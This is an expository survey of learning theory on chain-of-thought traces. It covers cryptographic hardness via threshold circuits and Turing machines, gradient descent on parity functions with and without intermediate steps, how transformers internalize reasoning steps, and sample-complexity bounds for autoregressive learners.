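Joshi and colleagues prove hardness by showing that iterated linear thresholds can simulate threshold circuits. They assume that, for some constant depth, no polynomial-time algorithm weakly learns threshold circuits of polynomial size. This assumption follows from several of the cryptographic assumptions above, including the hardness of RSA and DDH. If it holds, no polynomial-time algorithm learns iterated linear thresholds end to end, even if the algorithm is allowed to output any quickly computable rule.

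The gates of a circuit have different weights, but the generator simulating the circuit has to use the same weights at every step. The weights line up with the right-hand end of the growing string, so each time the generator adds a bit, every earlier bit moves one place to the left and is multiplied by a different weight. The generator can therefore store the weights of all the gates in one long list, arranged so that each gate's weights line up with its inputs when the generator computes that gate.

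Two additions make this work:

- Between the outputs of two gates, the generator writes a run of zeros. A zero contributes nothing to a weighted sum, so it doesn't matter which weights it meets.
- The input starts with an extra 1, which acts as a clock. At each step that should produce a zero, this 1 meets a very large negative weight, which forces the sum below the threshold. At a gate's turn it meets a weight of zero and has no effect.

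The runs of zeros get longer with every layer. For a circuit with n inputs, s gates and depth L, the construction needs up to (s + 2)^L · (n + 1) steps. With 100 inputs and 10 gates, this is about 175,000 steps at depth 3 and about 6 trillion at depth 10. The number of steps is polynomial only if the depth is constant, so the proof relies on circuits of constant depth.

Suppose a fast end-to-end learner exists. Given labelled examples from an unknown circuit, we can add the extra 1 and a fixed number of zeros in front of each input, keep the label, and run the learner. The padding depends only on the circuit's dimensions, so adding it doesn't require knowing the circuit. The resulting hypothesis predicts the circuit's output on new inputs, which contradicts the assumption that such circuits are hard to learn. This reduction cannot use a trace-supervised learner, because we would have to supply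 the outputs of the gates, which nobody can compute without the circuit.

Joshi and colleagues left open whether a more efficient simulation exists. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) found one in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*. Its number of steps grows only as s², regardless of the circuit's depth, and its number of weights grows as ns + s².

Their method chooses the gates' turns so that every connection between two gates has its own weight. If three gates write their outputs at steps 1, 2 and 3, the first gate's output is one place from the end of the string at the second gate's turn, and the second gate's output is one place from the end at the third gate's turn. The same weight then applies to both outputs, although the circuit may need two different ones. If four gates write at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7, the gaps between pairs of these numbers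 are 1 through 6, with no repeats, so no two connections share a weight. A set of numbers whose gaps are all different is called a Sidon set, and Erdős and Turán showed how to fit a Sidon set of s numbers into a range of about s².

The shorter simulation strengthens the hardness theorem because it works for polynomial-size circuits of any depth, including those that compute the pseudorandom functions of Goldreich and colleagues. Learning iterated linear thresholds end to end is therefore hard if any one-way function exists. This is the weakest cryptographic assumption in use, and it doesn't require RSA, lattice problems or any other particular problem to be hard. Learning the same class from traces still takes only linear programming.

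Magen and colleagues also tried the idea on an ordinary neural network that classifies small photographs. They recorded the outputs of the network's units as traces and trained a single repeated ReLU unit to reproduce them. The unit had no access to the network's weights, but it agreed with the network on about 99% of test images. Here too, the traces came from a network that had already learned the task.

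### Learning a Turing machine from its steps

The generator in an iterated linear threshold uses only the last d bits, so it cannot carry out a computation that needs more than d bits of memory, and increasing d adds more unknown weights. Yet a short program can run for a long time and use a lot of memory. Joshi and colleagues therefore looked for a class of generators in which the number of examples needed depends on the length of the program and not on its running time.

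They used Turing machines, a simple model of a computer. A head moves along a tape of symbols. At each step, the machine looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a table. The table gives the symbol to write, whether to move the head left or right or leave it in place, and the next state. The number of states, S, measures the length of the program.

In their class, each symbol of the trace records the new state, the symbol written and the move for one step of the machine. To produce the next step, the generator adds up all the moves so far to locate the head. It then searches the trace for the last symbol written at that position and looks up the current state and that symbol in the machine's table. Joshi and colleagues show how attention, the mechanism transformers use to retrieve information from earlier in a text, can carry out this search.

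Only the table is unknown, and a trace reveals its entries directly. Consider a machine with two states that checks whether a string contains a 1. It starts in state 1 on the blank cell to the right of the input and moves left until it finds a 1, then stays there in state 2. On the input 10 it takes the following steps:

| Step | State before | Symbol read | New state, symbol written, move |
|---|---|---|---|
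| 1 | 1 | blank | 1, 0, left |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, left |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2, 1, stay |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2, 1, stay |

The trace contains only the last column, but the learner can work out the state and the symbol read from the input and the earlier steps. Each row then gives one entry of the machine's table, so the four rows give four of its six entries. The machine never uses the other two, so the learner can fill them in arbitrarily. In this case, a single trace of four steps determines the answer on inputs of every length. A learner with only final answers would have to choose among 12⁶ (about 3 million) tables.

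For larger machines, the learner collects entries from many random traces. An entry that never appears in a large sample probably affects few new inputs, so a wrong guess about it does little harm. A machine with S states has (6S)^(3S) possible tables, or about 2 × 10^53 for ten states. The finite-class bound shows that about 12,700 traces are enough for 99% accuracy with 99% confidence in the ten-state case, whether the machine runs for a hundred steps or a million. The learner's computing time grows with T, because the learner has to read every trace, but remains polynomial.

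This class is as hard to learn from final answers alone as the pseudorandom functions, because a Turing machine with a secret key built into its table can compute any of those functions in polynomial time. The traces show the table entries that contain the key one by one, as the machine uses them.

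## What do neural networks do with parity, with and without the steps?

Neural networks trained by gradient descent usually fail to learn a parity function over a large hidden subset from inputs and answers alone. They learn it easily when each example also includes the parities of parts of that subset. Parity is hard only for some learning methods, while the cryptographic functions are hard for every fast algorithm if the assumptions hold. Parity therefore shows how the intermediate steps help gradient descent in particular, which is the method used to train language models.

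### Solving for the hidden subset

Gaussian elimination learns parity from about as many examples as there are input bits. Suppose there are three bits and the hidden subset contains the first and the third. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for the bits in the subset and 0 for the others. The examples 110 → 1, 011 → 1 and 111 → 0 then give three equations modulo 2:

- s₁ + s₂ = 1
- s₂ + s₃ = 1
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

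Subtracting the first from the third gives s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. In general, n + 10 random examples determine a subset of n bits with probability above 99.9%, so 40 examples are enough for 30 bits.

Errors in the labels spoil this method, because elimination adds equations and their errors accumulate. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the sum of 15 equations has the right label only about 52% of the time. With 30 bits, the learner can still draw 30 examples at a time and hope that all the labels are right, which happens in about 4% of attempts. With 1,000 bits, the chance is about 2 in 10^46. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for learning parity with noise (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, *Learning through Internalization*, 2026). Researchers conjecture that none exists, and some ciphers rely on it.

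### Why gradient descent gets so little information

Gradient descent trains a network in small steps. At each step it computes how the average error on the data would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves all the weights in the direction that lowers the error. The method works only if this average contains information about the target.

It contains very little for parity. As in the AC⁰ algorithm, a parity is a product of bits written as 1 or −1. Multiplying two different parities cancels the bits they share and leaves the parity of the bits that belong to only one of the subsets. This product is 1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, so its average is zero and the two parities are uncorrelated, even if their subsets differ by a single bit.

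With 30 input bits and a hidden subset of 15, there are 155,117,520 candidate parities. When the network's error is the squared difference between its output and the label, only one part of the gradient depends on the target. For each weight, this part is the average of the label times g(x), where g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. If g is scaled so that its square averages 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, by the same rule that applies to the weights in the AC⁰ algorithm. With 155 million candidates, the typical correlation is therefore at most about 1/12,500.

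An average over m random examples has a sampling error of about 1/√m, so the learner would need more than 155 million examples to detect such a small correlation, although 40 examples determine the answer. With 100 bits and a hidden subset of 50, there are about 10^29 candidate subsets.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proved a general version of this. For any fixed setting of the weights, the gradient will almost certainly be nearly the same whichever parity is the target. This holds for every architecture, so making the network deeper or wider does not help. The paper's experiments with parities agreed with the theory.

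The statistical-query model, which Kearns introduced, extends the argument to other methods that rely on averages. The learner asks for the average of some quantity between −1 and 1 that depends on an input and its label, and gets a reply that may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. Suppose every reply is what the average would be if the labels were coin flips. This reply is within the tolerance for every candidate whose correlation with the query is at most τ. The squared correlations add up to at most 1, so each query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates.

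With τ = 0.01, a query rules out at most 10,000 candidates, and the learner needs about 15,500 queries for the 30-bit problem. For the 100-bit problem with τ = 0.001, it needs about 10^23 queries. The bound does not apply to Gaussian elimination because that method combines individual examples exactly.

### Where gradient descent can succeed

These results do not show that every form of gradient descent fails on parity. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out that an earlier hardness theorem holds only if an adversary chooses the small errors in each gradient. Ordinary rounding errors may do less harm. Their own theorem keeps this assumption but allows for a finite sample, on which different parities are no longer exactly uncorrelated. It rules out learning in any polynomial number of gradient steps only when the sample is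 exponentially large. For samples of polynomial size, the number of steps it rules out depends on the sample size.

Batch size also matters. In stochastic gradient descent, each step uses only a few examples, so the gradient contains information about individual examples that averaging over a large batch would hide. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that this method can learn parities in polynomial time if the batches are small enough and the network starts from specially constructed weights. These weights do not depend on the target, but they are very different from the random weights that networks normally start from.

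Parity is also easier to learn when the hidden subset is small. If only 3 of 30 bits matter, there are 4,060 possible subsets, and gradient descent can find the right one. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that it does so in close to the least time known bounds allow.

One of the paper's examples uses a network that can compute a 4-bit parity only by combining the parities of two pairs of bits. Training the layers one at a time cannot work because no pair's parity is correlated with the answer, so the gradient is exactly zero. Training all the layers together succeeded in small experiments, so gradient descent can learn a parity of only four bits in several stages without seeing the intermediate values.

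### Testing one pair at a time

A trace for a parity function can list the parity of the first two hidden bits, then the first three, and so on up to the answer. Each entry is the XOR of two bits from the input or earlier in the trace. The learner isn't told which two, but it can test every pair separately.

Suppose there are four input bits and the hidden subset contains the first, second and fourth. The first entry in the trace is the XOR of bits 1 and 2. Three examples are enough to find this pair among the six possibilities:

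| Input | First entry in the trace | Pairs that this example rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 1 | 1 and 3; 2 and 4 |
| 0110 | 1 | 1 and 4; 2 and 3 |
| 1101 | 0 | 3 and 4 |

For 30 bits with 15 hidden, the trace has 14 entries. The learner has 435 pairs to test for the first entry and 903 for the last, because later pairs can include earlier entries. That makes 9,184 pairs in total, compared with 155 million subsets. Each random example rules out a wrong pair half the time, so 20 examples identify all the right pairs with 99% confidence. Gaussian elimination needs about 30 examples without the trace, because each one provides only one bit of information about the subset instead of 14.

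A learner that uses only averages can run the same tests. With bits written as 1 and −1, multiplying an entry by both bits of the right pair always gives 1, while using any wrong pair gives an average of 0. This difference of 1 is easy to detect, unlike a correlation of 1/12,500.

The entries can also follow the knockout arrangement described earlier, with the parities of pairs of hidden bits first, then the parities of groups of four, and so on up to the answer. This binary tree has four levels for 16 hidden bits, but the trace is no shorter. A trace could also omit some entries, but Malach shows that shorter traces make each step harder to learn.

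### Training networks on the steps

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that a neural network trained by gradient descent can learn parity from such a trace. They studied a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read. Half of the n input bits belong to the hidden subset, and the trace follows the tree. During training, the network receives the correct earlier steps when it predicts the next one, a method called teacher forcing. During testing, it has to use its own earlier steps.

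When a wide enough network is trained on the trace from random initial weights, stochastic gradient descent brings its average error over the training run below any chosen level after polynomially many updates. The required width is also polynomial. In the proof, the number of updates grows exponentially with the number of earlier bits that each step depends on. With the tree, each step depends on only two. Without the trace, the answer depends on n/2 bits, so the number of updates in the guarantee grows exponentially with n, which makes the guarantee useless.

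The same theorem covers every function that a polynomial-size circuit computes, if the trace lists the outputs of the gates. This includes the pseudorandom functions of Goldreich and colleagues. The theorem shows that ordinary gradient descent on a neural network is enough to learn the steps, whereas Malach's later theorem allows any suitable learning algorithm.

Wies and colleagues also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, an early language model, on parities with 8 to 256 input bits. The models learned easily when they were shown the intermediate steps. Without those steps, they already failed at 32 bits, where accuracy had not improved after more than 2 million training iterations. When a model did learn, its accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly to above 95%. A run that seems to make no progress may therefore just need longer, but the time required grew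 rapidly with the number of bits.

Kim and Suzuki proved a similar theorem for a one-layer transformer, where a single update is enough. For each entry in the trace, the network's attention takes a weighted average of the earlier bits, and a fixed function converts this average into the output. When the attention is divided equally between two bits, the average is 1 or −1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. The function outputs 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. It therefore computes XOR without training, so the network only has to learn which two bits to attend to.

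Training starts with attention spread equally over all the earlier bits. The gradient is of order 1/n² for the two correct bits and smaller for the others, because only the correct pair always matches the entry. One large update then moves almost all attention to the correct pair, for every entry at once. The theorem requires somewhat more than n² examples, teacher forcing, and a hidden subset whose size k is a power of 2.

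Without teacher forcing, training is harder because the network has to work from its own earlier steps, and a mistake in one step affects all the later ones. Kim and Suzuki solved this by adding random inputs without labels. If the network's output for one level of the tree is the same on nearly all of these inputs, the network has not yet learned that level, and a filter blanks out the levels above. The network then learns the tree one level at a time, in log₂ k updates. The training error is still computed by comparing each step with the correct one, so this method still needs traces.

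In their experiments, they trained one-layer transformers on 100,000 examples with 64 bits each, of which 8, 16 or 32 were in the hidden subset. With 32 hidden bits, the four training methods gave these results:

| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | No progress; the output stayed near 0, halfway between the two possible answers |
| Correct steps as targets, but the network works from its own earlier steps | Learned some of the steps but never the answer |
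| Correct steps as targets, with teacher forcing | Learned the parity |
| Correct steps as targets, with the filter | Learned the parity, one level at a time |

A transformer with several layers did not improve the first result. The second result shows that correct steps in the training data are not always enough. The answer depends on every level of the tree, so the network cannot predict it at all until it has learned all the levels below it.

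### When no subset is hidden

Networks also have trouble with the parity of all the input bits, where there is no subset to find. A network with random initial weights doesn't know the function in advance, so it still has to learn it from examples. Tsilivis and colleagues cite results showing that standard networks trained by gradient descent have difficulty even with fixed parities.

*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent, using teacher forcing on traces, trains a one-layer transformer to compute the parity of a whole string. The paper also describes a method that needs no training on parity. A transformer first learns to tell whether the first and last symbols of a string are equal, which is an XOR of two bits. Applying this comparison repeatedly gives the parity of the string.

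He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, compared several ways to train four-layer transformers to compute the parity of all the bits in inputs of 8 to 256 bits. In one method, which they call dense supervision, the network has to predict the parity of the first bit, the first two bits, and so on, at the corresponding positions in the input. The network does not receive these predictions as input, as it would with a trace, so it still computes the answer in a single pass.

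| Training and testing | Accuracy with 8 bits | Accuracy with longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on traces, writes a trace before answering | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trained on traces, but the trace is erased before the answer | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| Trained on answers alone | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Trained on answers, with meaningless filler symbols in place of the trace | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Dense supervision, answers in a single pass | At least 0.997 in most runs | At least 0.997 in most runs |

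Dense supervision succeeded in 15 of 18 runs across all lengths, and the other three stayed at 0.50. Training on answers alone did poorly even with 8 bits, where there are only 256 possible inputs and the network saw each about 6,000 times during training.

The last row shows that these transformers can compute parity in a single pass. In theory, one pass is enough if the network's numerical precision grows slowly with input length, because the network can then count the 1s. The networks trained on answers alone had the same number of layers, so they failed because training did not find suitable weights. The early targets in dense supervision involve only one or two bits, so gradient descent can probably learn those first.

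In the second row, erasing the trace reduced accuracy to chance because the trace-trained networks had learned to read the answer from the trace and had no other way to find it. As He and colleagues conclude, the drop comes from how these networks produce their answers and not from the task. The networks with dense supervision computed parity without a trace, so a transformer does not need one.

Longer training on answers did not help in a closely related task. Every permutation of five objects is either odd or even, and composing a sequence of permutations gives an odd one if the sequence contains an odd number of odd permutations. Transformers trained only to predict whether the result was odd or even stayed at 48% to 50% accuracy on sequences of 16 to 64 permutations. After 120,000 training steps, 12 to 20 times the normal number for these lengths, accuracy was still between 46% and 51%.

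Traces also improve a theoretical bound on a transformer's error on new inputs. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026), the bound for parity grows linearly with the number of bits when the transformer writes a trace, and exponentially when it does not. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the bound applies to an idealised learner that finds small weights that can be changed slightly with little effect on the error. The bound is also only an upper limit, so it does not prove that a learner without traces needs exponentially many examples. Gaussian elimination learns parity without traces and does not need that many.

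### Learning to answer without writing the steps

Two papers from 2026 prove that a transformer can learn a hidden parity from traces and then learn to answer without writing them. Both gradually hide more of the trace during training. Deng and colleagues had earlier used the same approach for tasks such as multiplication, but without a proof that it works.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, hide one level of the tree at a time. They use a transformer with as many layers as the tree has levels, and each stage of training teaches one layer. For 16 hidden bits, the schedule is as follows:

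| Stage | Parities still visible in the training examples | What the next layer learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pairs, groups of four, groups of eight | Parities of pairs, from the input bits |
| 2 | Groups of four, groups of eight | Parities of four bits, from the first layer's output |
| 3 | Groups of eight | Parities of eight bits, from the second layer's output |
| 4 | None | The answer, from the third layer's output |

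Zeros replace the hidden entries. By the time a level is hidden, an earlier layer can already compute it, so the new layer only has to find the right pairs. After the last stage, the network produces the answer in a single pass. Hiding the entries one at a time would take 15 stages instead of four.

Each stage in the theorem requires one update and somewhat more than n² new examples. The theorem's conditions are stricter than those of ordinary training. The designers choose in advance which layer handles which level of the tree, and they restrict each position's attention to lower levels. They also round the weights after each update so that later stages leave the finished layers unchanged. The network still has to learn which input bits belong to the subset.

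In an experiment with 30 input bits and 16 hidden ones, a four-layer network trained this way reached 100% accuracy. The error rose briefly each time a level disappeared and then fell back almost to zero. The attention in every layer had settled on the correct pairs.

The trained network computes the hidden parity from the input bits alone, so it always had the capacity to do so. Under the conditions of the hardness theorem, gradient descent on the answers alone would not have found these weights. The obstacle was therefore training, whereas in the earlier XOR example it was the linear predictor's limited capacity.

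Tsilivis and colleagues use a single-layer network that multiplies each input bit by a weight and adds up the results. A fixed function then outputs 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. To compute the hidden parity, the network needs a weight of 1 on every hidden bit and 0 on all the others. They use a trace of running parities, which starts with the first hidden bit alone, and remove its entries one at a time from the beginning.

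In the first phase, the network learns the whole trace, including its first entry. The weights for this entry are 1 on the first hidden bit and 0 elsewhere. Training then drops the first entry, and the network must use the same position to predict the second, which is the parity of the first two hidden bits. It already has the right weight for one of them, so it only has to add the other. Each later phase adds one more hidden bit, chosen from at most 30 input bits, whereas a learner that sees only the answers has to find all 15 hidden bits at once.

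The theorem guarantees that the final network is right on every input. In each phase, the number of examples needed grows roughly as n³, and the number of updates grows in proportion to n. The proof assumes the fixed odd-or-even function and a simplified form of attention that depends only on position. It also assumes that the weights are rounded after each phase, although experiments succeeded without rounding.

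They also tested the idea on an ordinary two-layer network, using 25 input bits, 12 hidden bits and errors in 10% of the labels. They gave the network the running parities as extra inputs during training, then measured its accuracy without them. Training on the bare inputs alone failed. Training succeeded when they removed the extra inputs gradually, and also when they used a random mixture of all the stages from the start. The stages therefore didn't need to come in order in this case, as long as the training data included examples with different numbers of steps.

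Networks that learn to skip the trace can become less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to keep a running total modulo various numbers. For modulo 2, the final total is the parity of all the bits. When the inputs came from a different distribution than in training, networks that wrote out every step did almost as well as before. Those that had learned to answer directly often did much worse, even if they were almost perfect on inputs like those in training, and their accuracy on the new inputs fell as more of the trace was removed. The network in the theorem avoids this problem because it has a built-in function for telling odd sums from even ones. An ordinary transformer has to learn that function from examples, which the researchers think is the main reason for the difference.

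## How many steps must be shown, and how many examples do they save?

How many steps a trace needs depends on how much each step can do. A rule that combines many bits at once gives a short trace but may be hard to find. Seeing the steps reduces the number of examples a learner needs. In most of the models below this saving is limited, while the saving in computing time can grow faster than any polynomial.

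### How finely to divide a computation

Malach introduced length complexity, a measure that depends on both a concept class and a class of rules for single steps. It is the smallest T such that, for every function in the concept class, some sequence of T rules ends with the function's value.

Seven steps are enough to compute any parity function on 64 bits, whatever the size of its hidden subset, if each step can be a half-space. The steps can count the 1s in the hidden subset and write the total in binary, starting with the highest digit. If the total is 37, the first step checks whether it is at least 64 and writes 0. The next checks whether it is at least 32 and writes 1, which leaves 5. The remaining checks, against 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, give 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The last digit is the parity. Each check is a half-space because earlier digits can be given negative weights. For example, a weight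 of −32 on the second digit subtracts 32 when that digit is 1. For n bits, the number of steps grows as log n, whereas the traces that Wies and colleagues used grow in proportion to n.

Malach also considered steps that are themselves parities, of at most k bits each. About n/k of these steps, arranged as a tree, compute any parity of n bits. A parity of all 64 bits takes 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 63 steps with k = 2, and 8 + 1 = 9 steps with k = 8. The table shows how much harder the shorter trace is for a learner that tests every possible group of k bits at each step.

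| Bits combined per step (k) | Steps | Groups to test, over all steps | Examples needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 290,000 | 25 |
| 4 | 21 | 25 million | 32 |
| 8 | 9 | 70 billion | 43 |
| 64 (no trace) | 1 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 71 |

Going from k = 2 to k = 8 makes the trace seven times shorter but the search about 240,000 times longer. Malach puts the search time for statistical query algorithms at roughly (n/k)^k, which grows exponentially with k. The number of examples needed changes much less, because each random example rules out about half of the wrong groups.

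Half-spaces avoid this trade-off because they need only seven steps, and linear programming finds each one in polynomial time without testing groups of bits. A shorter trace is harder to learn from only if its steps come from a class that is harder to learn.

The number of steps also depends on how much of the input a step can use. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) studies a simplified transformer in which only a fixed amount of information can pass from the earlier part of the text to the later part. This model needs at least on the order of n steps to compute the majority of n bits, even though a single half-space can compute it. It needs at least on the order of m steps to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph with m edges. The proof constructs pairs of inputs that have different answers but give the model identical information if the trace is too short.

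Malach left open whether some general property of a concept class, comparable to the VC dimension, determines its length complexity.

### Counting what a generator could do

The number of examples needed can also depend on the length of the trace, T. Joshi and colleagues point out that this number must grow in proportion to T if each step has its own rule, as in Malach's theorem. If a single generator from a finite class produces every step, the finite-class bound does not depend on T. For infinite classes, the effect of T depends on whether the learner sees the traces.

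Joshi and colleagues derive their bounds from Sauer's lemma, which states that a class of VC dimension d can label M strings in at most (eM/d)^d ways if M is at least d. The logarithm of this number replaces the logarithm of the class size, which is used for finite classes.

Suppose the learner has m traces of T symbols each. The generator chose each of these mT symbols after reading a particular string. Whether another generator reproduces all the traces depends only on what it writes after those mT strings.

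Without traces, the learner does not know which strings the generator read. There are two possible strings after one step, and the number doubles with each further step. Over T steps, that makes almost 2^T possible strings for each input, or almost m · 2^T in total. The table compares the two cases for d = 5 and m = 100.

| T | Strings that matter, with traces | Possible behaviours, with traces | Strings that matter, without traces | Possible behaviours, without traces |
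|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 2^50 | 105 million | 2^129 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 2^55 | 1.1 × 10^14 | 2^229 |

Doubling T adds 5 to the exponent with traces and 100 without them. For fixed accuracy and confidence, the number of examples needed therefore grows at most as d log T with traces and at most as dT without them.

### When longer traces require more examples

Joshi and colleagues proved that, without traces, some classes need a number of examples proportional to dT, although the bound looks larger than necessary because a generator follows only one path from each input. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) gives a simple example with d = 1.

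Each generator in the class has a hidden infinite sequence of bits. If the string so far matches the beginning of the sequence, the generator writes the sequence's next bit. Otherwise it writes 0. Suppose T = 3 and the hidden sequence begins 000101.

| Input | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 00 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

The three answers are the fourth, fifth and sixth bits of the sequence, which could be any three bits. In general, the inputs consisting of 1 to T zeros can have any combination of answers, so one answer gives no information about another. But the trace for the longest input contains all T answers.

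Suppose these T inputs are equally likely and the hidden bits that determine the answers are random. A learner without traces must guess the answer for any input it has not seen, and half of its guesses will be wrong. For 99% accuracy it must see about 98% of the inputs, which takes about 3.9T examples, or 3,900 when T is 1,000. With traces, the longest input in the sample reveals the answers for all shorter inputs, so about 460 traces are enough for 99% accuracy with 99% confidence, however large T is.

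Other classes fall between no growth and linear growth. Hanneke and colleagues proved that almost any growth rate in this range is possible without traces. They assume that the rate never decreases and that its value at T₁ + T₂ is at most the sum of its values at T₁ and T₂. To obtain a given rate, they restrict where the hidden sequence can contain a 1. If 1s can appear only at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, counted from an unknown starting point, a stretch of T positions contains at most √T places for a 1. The number of examples needed then grows as √T, because the other bits are known to be 0.

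If the number of different traces the class can produce from each input grows no faster than a fixed power of T, the number of examples needed grows at most as log T. But Hanneke and colleagues also proved that no single number, like the VC dimension, can both identify all the classes for which the number of examples grows slower than linearly and bound how fast it grows for each class.

### Removing the trace length from the bound

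With traces, the dependence on T disappears completely. Hanneke and colleagues proved this for every class of generators with finite VC dimension, when the alphabet is finite. Their bound contained an extra factor that can be exponential in d. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, removed that factor. For binary symbols, the number of traces needed is at most a constant times

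(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

This is also the best possible bound for learning to predict a single symbol. Learning to write a million correct symbols in a row therefore takes at most a constant factor more examples than learning to write one.

This may seem surprising, because a mistake at any step spoils the trace. Li showed that the simplest method, which picks any one generator that reproduces all the training traces, does need a number of examples that grows with log T for some classes. Li's own method avoids this growth but is impractical, because for every new input it has to build a graph of all the traces that the class could produce on that input and the training inputs.

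Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reached the same bound for binary symbols with a much simpler method. They train several generators, each on a random resample of the traces, and at each step output the symbol that most of them predict. On most inputs, the majority is right at every step, although different generators may make mistakes at different steps. The number of generators grows only as log(T/δ). For 99% confidence, 18 are enough for traces of 1,000 symbols and 28 for traces of a million.

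### Linear thresholds

For iterated linear thresholds that read the last d bits, traces reduce the number of examples known to be enough from about d² to about d. The d² figure comes from the finite-class bound and holds for any T, but Joshi and colleagues could not tell whether that many examples are necessary without traces.

Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions*, proved that learning from answers alone can require about d² examples once the number of steps, T, is at least d². A single half-space has only about d weights, but each weight can be a large number with many binary digits. The proof stores about d labels in the digits of each of about d weights, and the generator reads out the digits one at a time. To read out 21, for example, the generator subtracts 16 and writes 1. The remaining 5 is less than 8, so it writes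 0. It then subtracts 4 and writes 1, continuing until it has written 10101. The input determines which weight the generator reads and which digit becomes the answer, so there are about d² inputs whose answers can be any combination of bits.

The proof guarantees a VC dimension of only d²/3024², so it shows how the number of examples grows but gives no useful estimate for small d.

Hanneke and colleagues proved that about d examples are enough when the learner sees traces. Their learner chooses the half-space with the widest margin between the strings that lead to a 1 and those that lead to a 0. At most d + 1 of these strings determine that half-space, however many steps the traces contain.

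### How much one trace reveals

These bounds depend on the whole class and on the worst distribution of inputs. The value of a trace for a particular target depends on whether it helps the learner reject wrong hypotheses. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) defines a measure of this called chain-of-thought (CoT) information.

Consider a bad hypothesis, one that gives the wrong answer on more than a fraction ε of inputs. Let p be the probability that it produces both the right trace and the right answer on a random input. The CoT information I is the value of −ln p for the bad hypothesis that is hardest to detect, which is the one with the largest p. A bad hypothesis survives m examples with probability at most e^(−Im). The argument for finite classes then gives the same bound as before, with I in place of ε:

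m ≥ (ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / I.

For the 100-bit programs, 7,400 examples were enough for 99% accuracy with 99% confidence. Suppose every bad program produces a wrong trace or answer on at least half of the inputs. Then I is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, and 107 traces are enough. A learner that checks only answers may take a long time to detect a program that gets 1% of them wrong, but a learner that also checks traces will detect it quickly.

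Some traces don't reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose a function has two independent secret keys, one that determines the trace and another that determines the answer. A hypothesis with the right first key and the wrong second key always produces the right trace, so the learner can reject it only by its answers. The list of squares in the RSA problem is uninformative in the same way. If each trace instead contained a full description of the function, one example would be enough.

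Altabaa and colleagues tested the measure in simulations with finite automata, using the sequence of states as the trace. For strings of 10 symbols, the measure predicted that traces would cut the number of examples needed for perfect accuracy about 600-fold. The measured reduction was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. The predicted benefit increased with string length, probably because a longer string passes through more of the automaton's transitions. When the learner received only the first part of each trace, the early states provided most of the information, so a partial trace can be almost as useful as a complete one.

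The benefit was much smaller for iterated linear thresholds with d = 8, T = 16 and weights of −1, 0 or 1. The measure predicted a sixfold reduction, and the simulations showed about a fivefold one.

### Generators that choose at random

Language models usually choose each symbol at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. A trace then shows the symbols chosen but not their probabilities. In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) study learners that must estimate the probability that the final bit is 1. The paper measures the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

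They proved that, at constant confidence, a learner without traces needs at most about T/ε times as many examples as a learner with traces. The proof uses a learner that simply tries every possible trace:

1. Take the inputs that a trace-supervised learner would need, and write down every possible set of traces for them.
2. Run the trace-supervised learner on each set. One set is the true one, so at least one of the resulting predictors is probably good.
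3. Use new examples with only final answers to combine the predictors into one that does almost as well as the best of them.

If the trace-supervised learner needs 10 traces of 20 bits each, there are 2^200, or about 10^60, possible sets of traces. The number of new examples needed depends only on the logarithm of the number of sets, so it is proportional to 200/ε. A learner without the traces therefore needs a moderate number of extra examples, but trying every set would take an impossible amount of computing time.

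For some classes, the factor of T/ε is unavoidable. The comparison also requires the trace-supervised learner to be more accurate than the learner without traces, by a factor of 24 in the proof. If both are equally accurate, the ratio between the numbers of examples they need can be arbitrarily large.

The result also depends on how error is measured. In their paper on linear thresholds, Doron-Arad and colleagues consider predicting the more likely final bit, where even a tiny difference in probability matters. The VC dimension of this problem can be exponential in d, although their construction allows the number of steps to be doubly exponential in d.

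*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* also analyses a random version of the linear threshold, called a logistic generator, which writes a 1 with a probability that rises smoothly with the weighted sum of the last d bits. When T = d², learning takes about d/ε examples with traces and about d²/ε without them, ignoring logarithmic factors.

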